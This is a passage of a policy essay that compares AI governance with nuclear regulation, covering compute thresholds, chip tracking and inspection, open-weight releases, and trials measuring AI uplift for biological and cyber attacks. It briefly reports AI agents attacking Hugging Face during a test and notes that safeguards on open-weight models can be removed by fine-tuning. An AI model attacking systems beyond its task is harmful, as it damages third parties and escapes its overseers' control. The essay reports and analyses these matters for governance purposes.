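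Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, develop Rossi's objection more fully. They accept that splitting the atom is not inherently a weapon, but argue that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and that the bomb is clearly the application that matters most in relations between states. By contrast, they expect most uses of AI to be commercial, and many of its military uses to be in areas such as decision support.

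They add that nuclear weapons have an all-or-nothing value. Even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI depends on how well it performs. They allow that superintelligence might change this by giving its creator a lasting lead, but they regard it as an ambiguous and unproven concept.

All this is a good reason not to call AI a weapon, but a weaker reason to think it needs no exceptional controls, because its many harmless uses don't make the harmful ones less harmful. In an interview with Thompson (2026) in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared AI to a factory that produces cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once. It seems fair to conclude from this, as Thompson did, that the nuclear comparison holds for the parts of the technology that resemble nuclear weapons, and that an AI which improves spreadsheets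 has no nuclear parallel.

Clark proposes that companies work out with the government which outputs are unacceptable and then remove them. Anthropic did this for nuclear knowledge with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads. The method depends on the developer keeping control of the model.

Horowitz and Kahn also answer fears about dangerous knowledge by arguing that AI is only one of several things that make it easier for a country to acquire weapons of mass destruction. Having more people with physics doctorates is another, and nobody regulates advanced degrees as if they were weapons. The comparison holds fairly well for countries, which can train physicists if they want to, but less well for small groups. A doctorate takes years and produces one physicist, whose supervisors and colleagues have time to notice odd behaviour, whereas a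 developer can run thousands of copies of a model for anyone with an account.

### What a restriction costs

The reply's best argument is about what society would lose from a restriction. Banning private nuclear bombs sacrifices very little, because nobody needs one for any other purpose than as a weapon, so even weak evidence of danger justifies the ban. Restricting a general-purpose technology could mean giving up medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth, so whoever proposes it needs much better evidence, both that the danger is large and that the rule would reduce it.

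Suppose again, using invented numbers, that AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 100 million people, or 100,000 expected deaths. A rule that removes a tenth of that risk saves 10,000 lives in expectation. If the same rule delays medical advances that would have saved 20,000 people, it does more harm than good. If the chance of disaster is one in a hundred, the rule saves 100,000 lives in expectation, far more than the 20,000 lost to the delay. Banning a bomb gives up almost no benefits, so a ban does more good than harm at almost any probability of disaster.

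Brakel's appeal to a possible disaster therefore isn't enough to justify any particular rule. LeCun's test is also flawed, because it compares a world with AI to a world without it, when the choice in nearly every proposal is between AI with some rule and AI without that rule. For example, people can believe that humanity is much better off with aviation and still want pilots to have licences.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2021) used nuclear power to make a related objection to projects that promote AI for good causes. She argued that even if nuclear electricity were perfectly clean, no amount of good applications would offset the bad ones. She is right if a rule can stop the bad uses without restricting the good ones, but when a rule restricts both, the loss of good uses has to be weighed against the harm prevented.

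Steven Koonin (2026), a former US under secretary for science, argues in *Regulating AI Development* that AI's benefits would make restraint politically hard to sustain. He calls this the beneficial applications challenge. He thinks nuclear restraint was comparatively easy because the main application of nuclear weapons is mass destruction, and most states that held back gave up only a programme they might have had. Restraint on AI would mean giving up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields. Oncologists, farmers, software developers and teachers would oppose it, and he doubts that any administration could resist them indefinitely, even if it had signed an agreement.

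Koonin also thinks public hostility to AI would not make restraint easier, because American critics mostly object to AI's energy use and to how people apply it in areas such as hiring or policing, not to the country's lead in developing it.

This is a prediction about what voters will tolerate, not about what would be good for them. Most of the benefits that Koonin says are arriving now come from existing models, which would stay in use under a limit on training more capable ones. People would lose whatever future models might have brought, but that loss is almost as abstract as the loss of a weapons programme that a state never started. Nuclear power is also a difficult case for his argument, because it had obvious peaceful uses, yet AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* lists it among technologies on which existing institutions have achieved a long-term pause. Koonin's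 argument is much stronger against a rule that would take away tools that doctors and programmers use every day.

Patel prefers to compare AI with industrialisation. He was responding to a dispute in which the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to let the military use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The analyst Ben Thompson had argued that if AI is like nuclear weapons, no government would let a private company dictate terms to the military.

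Patel replies that a bomb does one thing, while AI has thousands of applications and will transform the whole economy. By Thompson's logic, governments could have requisitioned any factory during the Industrial Revolution. Industrialisation led to aerial bombing, poison gas and eventually the atomic bomb, but free societies regulated those particular weapons without giving the state control of industry as a whole. Patel wants them to do the same with AI by banning destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, that would be unacceptable if a human carried them out.

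The history is less reassuring than Patel suggests. Governments agreed to ban poison-gas shells in 1899, but armies used gas anyway in the First World War. With the atomic bomb, governments went further than banning a use, by controlling uranium and plutonium long before anyone can make a weapon from them. This is the kind of early control Patel hopes to avoid for AI.

He would not accept a private company being the only organisation able to build robot armies and superhuman hackers if its lead might let it take over the world. But he expects many developers to compete. If he is right that competition makes private development tolerable, a rule that drives out competitors could also make AI more dangerous.

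Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) argued the opposite in *Foreign Policy* the same month. He thinks people are too quick to compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, and that nuclear weapons are a better comparison because of AI's systemic risks, the brinkmanship and speculation of its early years, and the inadequacy of institutions. Most of these similarities are in how governments and markets have behaved, so they can hold even if Patel is right about the technology.

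### How weak LeCun thought AI was

LeCun accepts that the argument about benefits depends on the size of the risk. In 2023 he told TIME that for people who believe the risks are existential, "the trade-off is not a trade-off". He thought that belief was a big leap, partly because AI was so weak. He pointed out that people had been able to download generative models for several years without any massive wave of the disinformation, cyberattacks or engineered pathogens that critics had predicted. He also thought large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would not lead to intelligent machines.

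That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2023 and early 2024, but it describes an earlier generation of AI. LeCun has partly updated his view. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that in 2026 he called language models superhuman at translation and some coding, but still saw no path from them to human-level intelligence. He still has a professional interest in that conclusion, because AMI Labs, which he founded after leaving Meta, is building an alternative to language models.

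In Seoul that October, he said that AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). These are large exceptions. Cyberattacks consist largely of software, so a model that is useless at running a household can still be good at breaking into a computer network.

LeCun also said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He is closer to his opponents than his tone suggests, because they also want standards and mainly disagree with him about how strict these should be and who should enforce them. His remark about fine-tuning is hard to reconcile with his support for open release, because users of an open-weight model can remove the precaution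 by fine-tuning it again.

### Products and research

LeCun and Rossi concluded in Cannes that governments may regulate products but should leave research free. Rossi argued that AI research is a tool for reducing the risks of AI. Koonin draws a similar line for a different reason, arguing that governments can regulate how people use AI within their own borders, but no country can limit on its own what others develop.

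He makes an exception for a few narrow international agreements, covering AI that helps design biological or chemical weapons, AI-enabled attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons, and lethal weapons that operate without meaningful human control. In these cases the harm is severe and the lost benefits are small. He models the agreements on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans specific things, rather than on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This applies the argument about lost benefits sensibly, since it makes a rule's strictness depend on how much good the rule would prevent.

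Rules that cover only products can miss harm that happens earlier. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, not while working for a customer, so a rule that applied only from the point of sale would have come too late. Anthropic's policy proposals had focused on blocking or deterring the deployment of dangerous systems. In October 2026, it said governments may also need to target the pace of development, because if AI automates AI research, progress could outrun safety measures and the officials who oversee them.

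"Research" is also too broad a term. It covers both a graduate student's study of why a small model gives false answers and the training of a new frontier model. Rossi's point about reducing risk applies very well to the student's work but only sometimes to the training run. Nuclear law already lets anyone study nuclear physics but requires an American university to have a licence to operate a research reactor. A compute threshold can draw a similar line for AI, since papers and small experiments fall far below it. Brakel pointed out in Cannes that the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded, both used such a threshold.

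Open-weight models are hard to place in this division because releasing one both publishes research and launches a product. LeCun defends open release by arguing that it puts more eyes on the code and creates a more diverse community of developers. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, Lessig, a Harvard law professor who has represented OpenAI whistleblowers, calls this kind of argument "obviously fallacious" and says nobody protected the world from nuclear war that way.

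Lessig's remark is too simple. Openness has made much ordinary software safer because anyone who finds a flaw can report it and everyone can install the fix. But it does less to make AI models safer, because an attacker who has downloaded one has no reason to install a fix that makes it refuse harmful requests.

In 2026 some developers want evidence before they decide to release a model's weights openly. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company trained versions of its models to comply with harmful requests, to see what the models could do without safeguards. Outside testers mostly assessed whether the models would add to the risk from open-weight models already available, and found no meaningful increase.

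This comparison makes sense for a single developer, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is free. But if every developer reasons this way, each release raises the baseline for the next, and the total risk can grow a lot without anyone failing a test. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best open-weight models about six months behind the best closed ones and expects this gap to last. It considers six months useful time for seeing a danger coming and preparing for it. That is a much better position than Hinton's image of bombs in a shop implies, though six months is still a short time to pass a law.

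### Fission instead of the bomb

Rossi's objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons suggests a fairer comparison. If weapons are one application of a wider technology, then AI should be compared with that technology, fission, which is used in power stations as well as bombs. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* calls nuclear technology "inherently dual-use" for this reason. Anthropic also suggests in its roadmap that rules for the most advanced models may need to be "closer to nuclear energy or financial regulation" than to how governments treat software today.

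Even if critics show that AI is unlike a bomb, the case for nuclear-style regulation remains. A nuclear reactor is a more accurate comparison, and it supports licensing instead of a state monopoly. That should concern people who worry about competition even more, since licensing is the measure most likely to shield large companies.

If AI is compared with fission, promoting the technology also becomes part of the policy. Roehrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation*, recounts how President Eisenhower presented "Atoms for Peace" in 1953 as a way to share civilian nuclear technology while preventing the spread of weapons. Law and Ho also look for lessons in the dual mission of the IAEA, the agency that resulted. A similar agency for AI might offer countries access to powerful models if they accept inspections. Countries would be easier to persuade to join than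 if a treaty only forbade things, and the access would answer part of Koonin's worry about lost benefits. But Roehrlich, a historian of the IAEA, adds that Eisenhower's proposal was also an attempt to legitimise nuclear technology despite its risks. An agency with a duty to promote AI could similarly legitimise the companies that build it.

Nuclear power also shows how much a society can lose by holding back a useful technology. *Regulations based on vibes don't work*, a 2025 opinion piece in *The Hill*, calls the failure to expand nuclear power one of the great tragedies of the modern era, and cites more than 8 million deaths a year from fossil-fuel pollution. Reactors could have prevented only some of these deaths, since much of the pollution comes from vehicles. Regulation is also only one of the reasons countries built so few reactors. But even one percent of those deaths would be 80,000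 a year.

Just Security warns people who want AI to develop quickly that a serious AI accident could destroy public support, as happened with nuclear energy, and lead to far more burdensome rules. Supporters of AI might therefore do well to accept moderate rules before an accident happens.

Even fission is not a close match. *Analysis of key AI analogies*, which compares AI with seven things, including fission and the Industrial Revolution, argues that no precedent would fit closely across the fifty or more features that matter for governance. An especially important difference for regulators is that the same AI model can help a biologist or an attacker without any conversion. Ordinary reactor fuel must be enriched much further before it can be used in a bomb, and that takes equipment inspectors can look for.

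## Whether AI can be controlled as uranium is

To control AI as they control uranium, governments need a bottleneck in AI development comparable to enrichment. In most proposals, that bottleneck is chips. The expert version of *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes treating advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium".

Chips, though, are more like centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, than like uranium itself. Sastry and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), note that a chip does the processing instead of undergoing it. A data centre is then like an enrichment plant, a training run is like enrichment, and the finished weights are like the enriched uranium. Governments can control both centrifuges and enriched uranium, but they can control chips far better than weights.

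| Step | Can outsiders see it? | Can they count it? | Can someone copy it? | Can a government seize or stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore | Yes, at mines and mills | By weight | No | Yes |
| Enrichment | Usually, since plants are large and scatter telltale particles | By centrifuges, and by uranium in and out | Only by building another plant | Yes |
| Fissile material | With radiation detectors | By weight | No | Yes |
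| Nuclear weapon | Missiles and bombers more easily than warheads | With inspections | Only with more fissile material | Yes |
| AI chips | Hardly, once they leave the factory | By serial number | Only in a few factories | Yes |
| Data centre | Yes, if it is large | By chips and power use | Only with more chips | Yes, by cutting the power |
| Training run | Not from outside | By operations, with access to the chips | Yes, with enough chips | Only while it is running |
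| Weights | No | No | Yes, at almost no cost | Not reliably, once copies exist |

Advanced AI chips come from fewer suppliers than sensitive nuclear goods do. According to Sastry and colleagues, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear export controls. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using circuit-printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Governments could therefore track new chips fairly easily. But chips give off no radiation, so border guards have more trouble detecting them than nuclear material.

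### What the IAEA counts

IAEA inspectors plan their work around the "significant quantity", which the agency's 2022 safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The figure rises to 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, or about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, because a bomb-maker would still have to enrich it.

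The agency combines this with a conversion time, its estimate of how long a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, and pure plutonium compounds one to three weeks. Plutonium still inside spent fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. Inspectors have to visit often enough to notice a missing significant quantity before it could be converted, so they check a store of separated plutonium much more often than a store of fresh reactor fuel.

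A bomb can be made with less than the IAEA's "significant quantity", though people often describe that quantity as the minimum. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, at its member states' expense. The threshold therefore depends partly on budgets, even in the nuclear field.

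A state might take nuclear material all at once or a little at a time. It could hide the loss with dummy fuel assemblies, false records or material borrowed from another plant during an inspection. Inspectors respond with seals, cameras, weighing and laboratory samples. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known attempt in about 50 years to divert a significant quantity from a facility under comprehensive safeguards.

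States that wanted a bomb built secret facilities. Afina and Lewis count Iraq in the late 1980s as the one exception to the International Atomic Energy Agency's success, but Baker also lists Iran, Libya and Syria. Iraq's secret programme used buildings next to declared ones. After the Gulf War exposed it in 1991, the agency negotiated stronger agreements, called Additional Protocols, which let inspectors visit undeclared sites and swab surfaces for particles of nuclear material. The main weakness of nuclear inspection has been finding secret facilities, not accounting for declared material, and the same would probably be true for AI.

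### A significant quantity of computation

The equivalent for AI would be the amount of training computation above which nobody can rule out a dangerous model. Suppose a government sets it at 10²⁶ operations, the figure in President Biden's executive order. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that researchers use as a yardstick, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that training achieves 30 percent of that. At that rate, one chip would need about 10,700 years to reach the threshold, 10,000 chips would need a little over a year, and 100,000 would need 39 days. Inspectors would track the number of chips and how long they run, much as the IAEA tracks kilograms of material and time.

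By one measure, chips would be easier to track than uranium. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites the research group Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. A hundred thousand chips are about half a percent of that total, whereas 25 kilograms is only about 0.002 percent of the world's highly enriched uranium. Inspectors could therefore detect a large training run with much less exact accounts than they need for uranium.

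But nobody knows where to set the limit on training computation. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which would ban training above a set amount of computation. Their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. By comparison, the IAEA and the US Department of Energy differ by a factor of two on how much plutonium is needed for a bomb.

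The gap is so wide because the number of operations used to train a model is a poor measure of what it can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any expert can check against an objective standard. No comparable measurement detects in advance the harm an AI system might do. Eight kilograms of plutonium is worrying whoever has it, but training with 10²⁶ operations may or may not produce a model that helps someone make a virus.

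### Whether there is anything to inspect

Koonin thinks this approach is hopeless. He argues that the IAEA can function only because inspectors have plants to visit, materials to weigh and traces to detect. AI researchers, by contrast, publish their methods, anyone can copy a model's weights in seconds, and a cluster training a language model looks from outside like one forecasting the weather. He writes that a determined developer needs only "a credit card and a cloud account". He ranks nuclear weapons as the easiest to detect and AI as the hardest, with biological weapons in between because companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences.

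Koonin is right about weights, and mostly right that outsiders can't tell what a data centre is computing. But his argument is much stronger for small models than for frontier ones. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting enough computing power for 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million. A customer who spends that much deals with a cloud company that knows who is paying, and governments can require the company to check. The payment in Koonin's credit card example could therefore serve as a checkpoint, at least for large runs.

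Baker made the opposing case three years before Koonin wrote. The proposed system would work roughly as follows:

1. States declare where every advanced AI chip is, and each chip carries a unique identifier.
2. Inspectors monitor chip factories, including the materials they buy and what leaves their gates.
3. At a data centre, inspectors pick identifiers at random and ask to see those chips.
4. Features built into the chips keep a tamper-evident record of their activity, which inspectors use to check that training followed the rules.

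The third step takes little work because inspectors need to check only a small random sample of chips. If an operator has secretly shipped away a tenth of its chips, an inspector who asks to see 50 at random has a 99.5 percent chance of finding at least one missing. The total workload also looks manageable. The IAEA was carrying out about 2,900 inspections a year when Baker wrote, and the world has an estimated 100 to 1,000 large data centres.

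Baker's optimism depends on the fourth step, which is the difficult one. Engineers would first have to develop affordable ways of checking chips without exposing trade secrets, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system that they could expand later. Baker did this work as a contractor with OpenAI's policy team, a month before OpenAI's leaders proposed an IAEA for superintelligence, but states these conditions openly in the report.

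They had not been met two years later. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check what chips are doing. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the hardware methods until engineers make substantial progress on them. Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, but they work only if someone inside is willing to talk.

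Until the hardware is ready, inspectors have cruder tools. They can compare the electricity a data centre uses with what its declared chips should need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes this check as a way to find undeclared chips. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further by requiring owners to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors can't establish, and to let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This would almost certainly work, but a country would lose the use of those chips.

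The IAEA may also be the wrong nuclear precedent for AI. In the five recognised weapon states, it checks only selected facilities under voluntary agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. An AI agreement would have to begin with the leaders, the United States and China. A closer precedent is the treaties that let Washington and Moscow inspect each other's missiles. Under one of them, inspectors counted a missile's warheads through a soft cover that hid their design. Checking chips without seeing a company's model would need a similar compromise.

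### Undeclared data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into tracking new chips, monitoring known sites and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, as it did in Iraq.

Their analysis depends heavily on cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the kind of equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with no distinctive cooling. In the satellite study they cite, a computer program identified every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

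Ten thousand chips is therefore roughly the smallest site that can be found when nobody has tried to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this estimate rests on one public study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think a determined state might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger number would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a hidden run on 100,000 H100s is technically feasible on the seabed, but probably much harder than other ways of cheating.

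Inspectors who suspect a secret enrichment plant can swab its walls for uranium particles, which may remain even after the owner has removed the equipment. Chips leave no similar trace. More efficient chips will also make secret computing harder to find, because satellites detect heat and cooling equipment, and each new generation can do more computation with the same 10 megawatts.

### A threshold that keeps falling

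The IAEA's significant quantities for uranium date from its first safeguards glossary, published in 1980. A compute threshold wouldn't last nearly as long, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year.

The run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years today on 1,000 chips, which are too few for satellites to find reliably. After three years of progress at the slowest of those rates, the same chips could train an equally capable model in under five months. After one year at the fastest rate, they could do it in about two months. A group might then be able to train a dangerous model without satellites detecting its data centre.

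Other developments make the threshold less effective. Developers are learning to spread one training run over many small sites. They can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

Regulators can keep lowering the threshold, and Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing it at least once a year. But each reduction extends the rule to more developers and smaller computing facilities. If the threshold stays the same, the rule will eventually cover expensive models but not cheaper ones of equal ability. Barnett concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need to restrict some research as well. Nuclear law has not had to restrict research to keep the significant quantity meaningful, because no published paper will make it possible to build a bomb with a gram of plutonium.

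### Released weights

Governments lose most of the control that chips provide once a model is trained. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, so they fit on a portable drive. Training a model may take 100,000 chips, but running a copy takes only a few. A government that controls chips can't keep a small group from running a single copy, but it can still limit how many copies someone runs at once, which matters to anyone who wants thousands of AI agents.

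Released model weights let someone with moderate skill skip training, the step that requires large numbers of chips. The closest nuclear counterpart is a published bomb design, but Sastry and colleagues cite historical research showing that having a design has often not been enough for a country to build a bomb.

A country can prove that it has given up its bomb programme, as South Africa did by dismantling its own and letting inspectors check. Nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted a model, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, while Koonin favours investing in defences because models are easy to copy. Barnett's plan is more likely to prevent a catastrophe if governments can agree on it in time, but Koonin's would still do some good if they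 can't.

How much time they have depends partly on open-weight models. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the best of these are about six months behind the best closed models. If so, a rule covering only closed models would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by about that long.

A large lead in chips doesn't seem to lengthen that delay much. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 1.12 million of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, or about 5.5 percent, are attributed to China. Most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres, so the American lead is probably at least eight to one. Yet Barnett's examples of top open models include Kimi, from a Chinese company. Chinese developers can read the same research papers as everyone else, and a count of owners misses any chips they rent abroad. For comparison, the Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb.

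Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Horowitz and Kahn mention reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China, but there are few formal records of smuggled chips, so any total is a rough guess. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips worldwide may be unaccounted for, including any smuggled ones, which suggests a ceiling. That would be enough for ten training runs of 100,000 chips each, though one buyer is very unlikely to have them all.

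### Who may have the chips

Whoever controls an essential input also decides who may compete. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" to back up an international AI agency, and describes today's export controls as a way to keep that option open. If such an agreement worked, a company in a country outside it would find it very hard to train a frontier model, even if its plans were safe.

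Small companies inside the agreement could suffer too. Barnett wants governments to limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and steer them towards renting chips over the internet. This would keep the chips in a few large, trackable data centres and probably make inspection much easier. But some of the largest cloud companies, including Google and Microsoft, develop AI models themselves, so a start-up might have to rent from a competitor. Governments could require cloud companies to serve everyone on equal terms, and anyone who supports Barnett's proposal for safety reasons should probably want that rule too.

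The same conflict affects chip manufacturing. Barnett calls the small number of suppliers "a governance asset" and wants governments to preserve it. But competition authorities have been looking for ways to increase competition in those markets, according to Sastry and colleagues. More chip makers would lower chip prices for AI start-ups but give inspectors more factories to watch.

If foreign companies can get around AI controls, the controls would still protect large American companies from new competitors at home who obey the law, but not from foreign ones who ignore it. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get, and they expect Chinese companies to catch up in chipmaking eventually. Koonin adds that open societies would comply visibly while authoritarian governments could treat the rules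 as optional. An honest start-up would then pay for inspections and wait for permission, while a company using smuggled chips would do neither.

Controls that leak can still be useful if they cause a delay. Sastry and colleagues suggest that limits on computing power may mostly affect when people get an ability, and that society should use the time to prepare. For now, a rule that applied only to training runs on 100,000 chips would burden very few companies, all of them rich. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison shows that the draft treaty on superintelligence would start monitoring at a much lower level, 16 H100s. That many chips fit in two servers, and many university laboratories and start-ups could obtain them.

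## What tests and incidents show about the harm AI can do

Controls on chips and training runs are worthwhile only if the AI they hold back could do great harm, and comparing AI to nuclear weapons sets a very high standard for that harm. The United States dropped one atomic bomb on Hiroshima and one on Nagasaki. Estimates of the deaths in the two cities by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to 210,000, with roughly half on the first day.

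The effects of a nuclear explosion are also predictable. Engineers who know a bomb's power, the height of the explosion and the layout of the city can estimate fairly well how far the blast and fire will reach. The United States was confident enough in its uranium bomb to drop it on Hiroshima without a test explosion of that design.

Before the first nuclear test, of a plutonium bomb in July 1945, scientists at Los Alamos bet on the size of the explosion. Their guesses ranged from nothing to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT, and the test showed that it was about 20,000. No single test can settle how dangerous AI is, so the evidence has to come from trials with volunteers, reports of attacks and the opinions of experts.

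### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Biological weapons are the usual example of how AI could kill as many people as nuclear weapons. Researchers study this risk by measuring uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with other tools. In a typical study, one group gets AI and the internet, another gets only the internet, and both attempt the same tasks.

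AI was already very strong on written tests by early 2025. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices benefit too. In the study, 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology worked on a range of problems on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. AI working alone often did better than novices using it, so the novices weren't getting the best results it could produce.

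Nearly all of this advantage disappeared in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, with 153 novices over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. All participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory without a teacher or a written protocol. One group could use the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

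So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters to AI multiplying it by two and a half. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks afterwards, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. If 50 in every 1,000 novices could do such a task without AI, between 37 and 131 could do it with AI. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

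Laboratory work depends on manual skill, which a chatbot can describe but can't give to a user. The models also made frequent mistakes on one of the harder tasks, and novices would struggle to notice them. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, so the trial is better evidence that practical skill matters than of what AI can do at the end of 2026.

It also tested only part of an attack. Someone who can make a harmless virus in a laboratory that others have stocked would still have to obtain dangerous materials, produce a weapon and use it without getting caught. But a determined attacker could spend more than eight weeks on the work.

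*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) examined entire plans instead of laboratory work. The team, mostly at Amazon, recruited 527 non-experts to test a model before its release. The participants planned chemical, biological or radiological attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties, or the smuggling of nuclear material. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

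Compared with web search, AI made a material difference only to the radiological plans, which involved spreading radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. After Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters, a repeat test no longer found that difference. For the biological plans written with AI, the experts' lowest average estimate of the chance of mass casualties was 2.6 percent. The estimates are informed guesses, since nobody could carry out the plans to check. The target of 100 casualties is about a thousandth of the lowest estimate of deaths from the atomic bombings in 1945.

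Smaller tests are much harder to interpret. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, some with the company's new model and others with an existing one, Kimi K3. One participant earned about 85 percent of the Kimi group's combined score. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial can't support that conclusion because it had too few participants to rule out an effect and no group that used only the internet for comparison. A trial large enough to give a clear answer costs far more, which will matter if regulators ever require one before a model is released.

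Researchers have given the least attention to the people most able to use AI's help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that a lone attacker mainly gains information from AI, while an organised group can combine that information with skills and equipment it already has. No published laboratory trial seems to have tested how much AI helps experienced biologists.

The nearest evidence comes from expert ratings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Mythos 5.1 model reports that biology experts rated how much the model helps at a median of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. None rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist. Separately, nine biologists with doctorates used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and seven said they could not have done it without the model. Anthropic's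 extra safeguards are partly a precaution, because the company finds it hard to say with full confidence whether the model would significantly help people with basic training. It doesn't think the model can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

### Hacking

Hacking requires no manual skill, so AI can do much more of the work itself. But in the first large trial of whether AI helps less skilled attackers, any benefit was too small to be statistically significant, and people with AI almost never succeeded at the harder challenges. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned the trial from the American research organisation RAND. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the randomised trial, which had 157 participants and ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

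That result was out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, also at RAND, compared people with the AI agents available in April 2026. They concluded that these agents made hacking far more accessible than the chatbots of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. The agents did the difficult parts, so novices didn't need more skill than before.

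AI now makes a large difference for people with some experience. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 people by experience in penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. One person in each pair could use an AI coding agent. After eight hours on identical test networks, those with AI averaged 66 points for the weaknesses they found, and those without averaged 27. Thirteen of the 20 with AI got into the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without.

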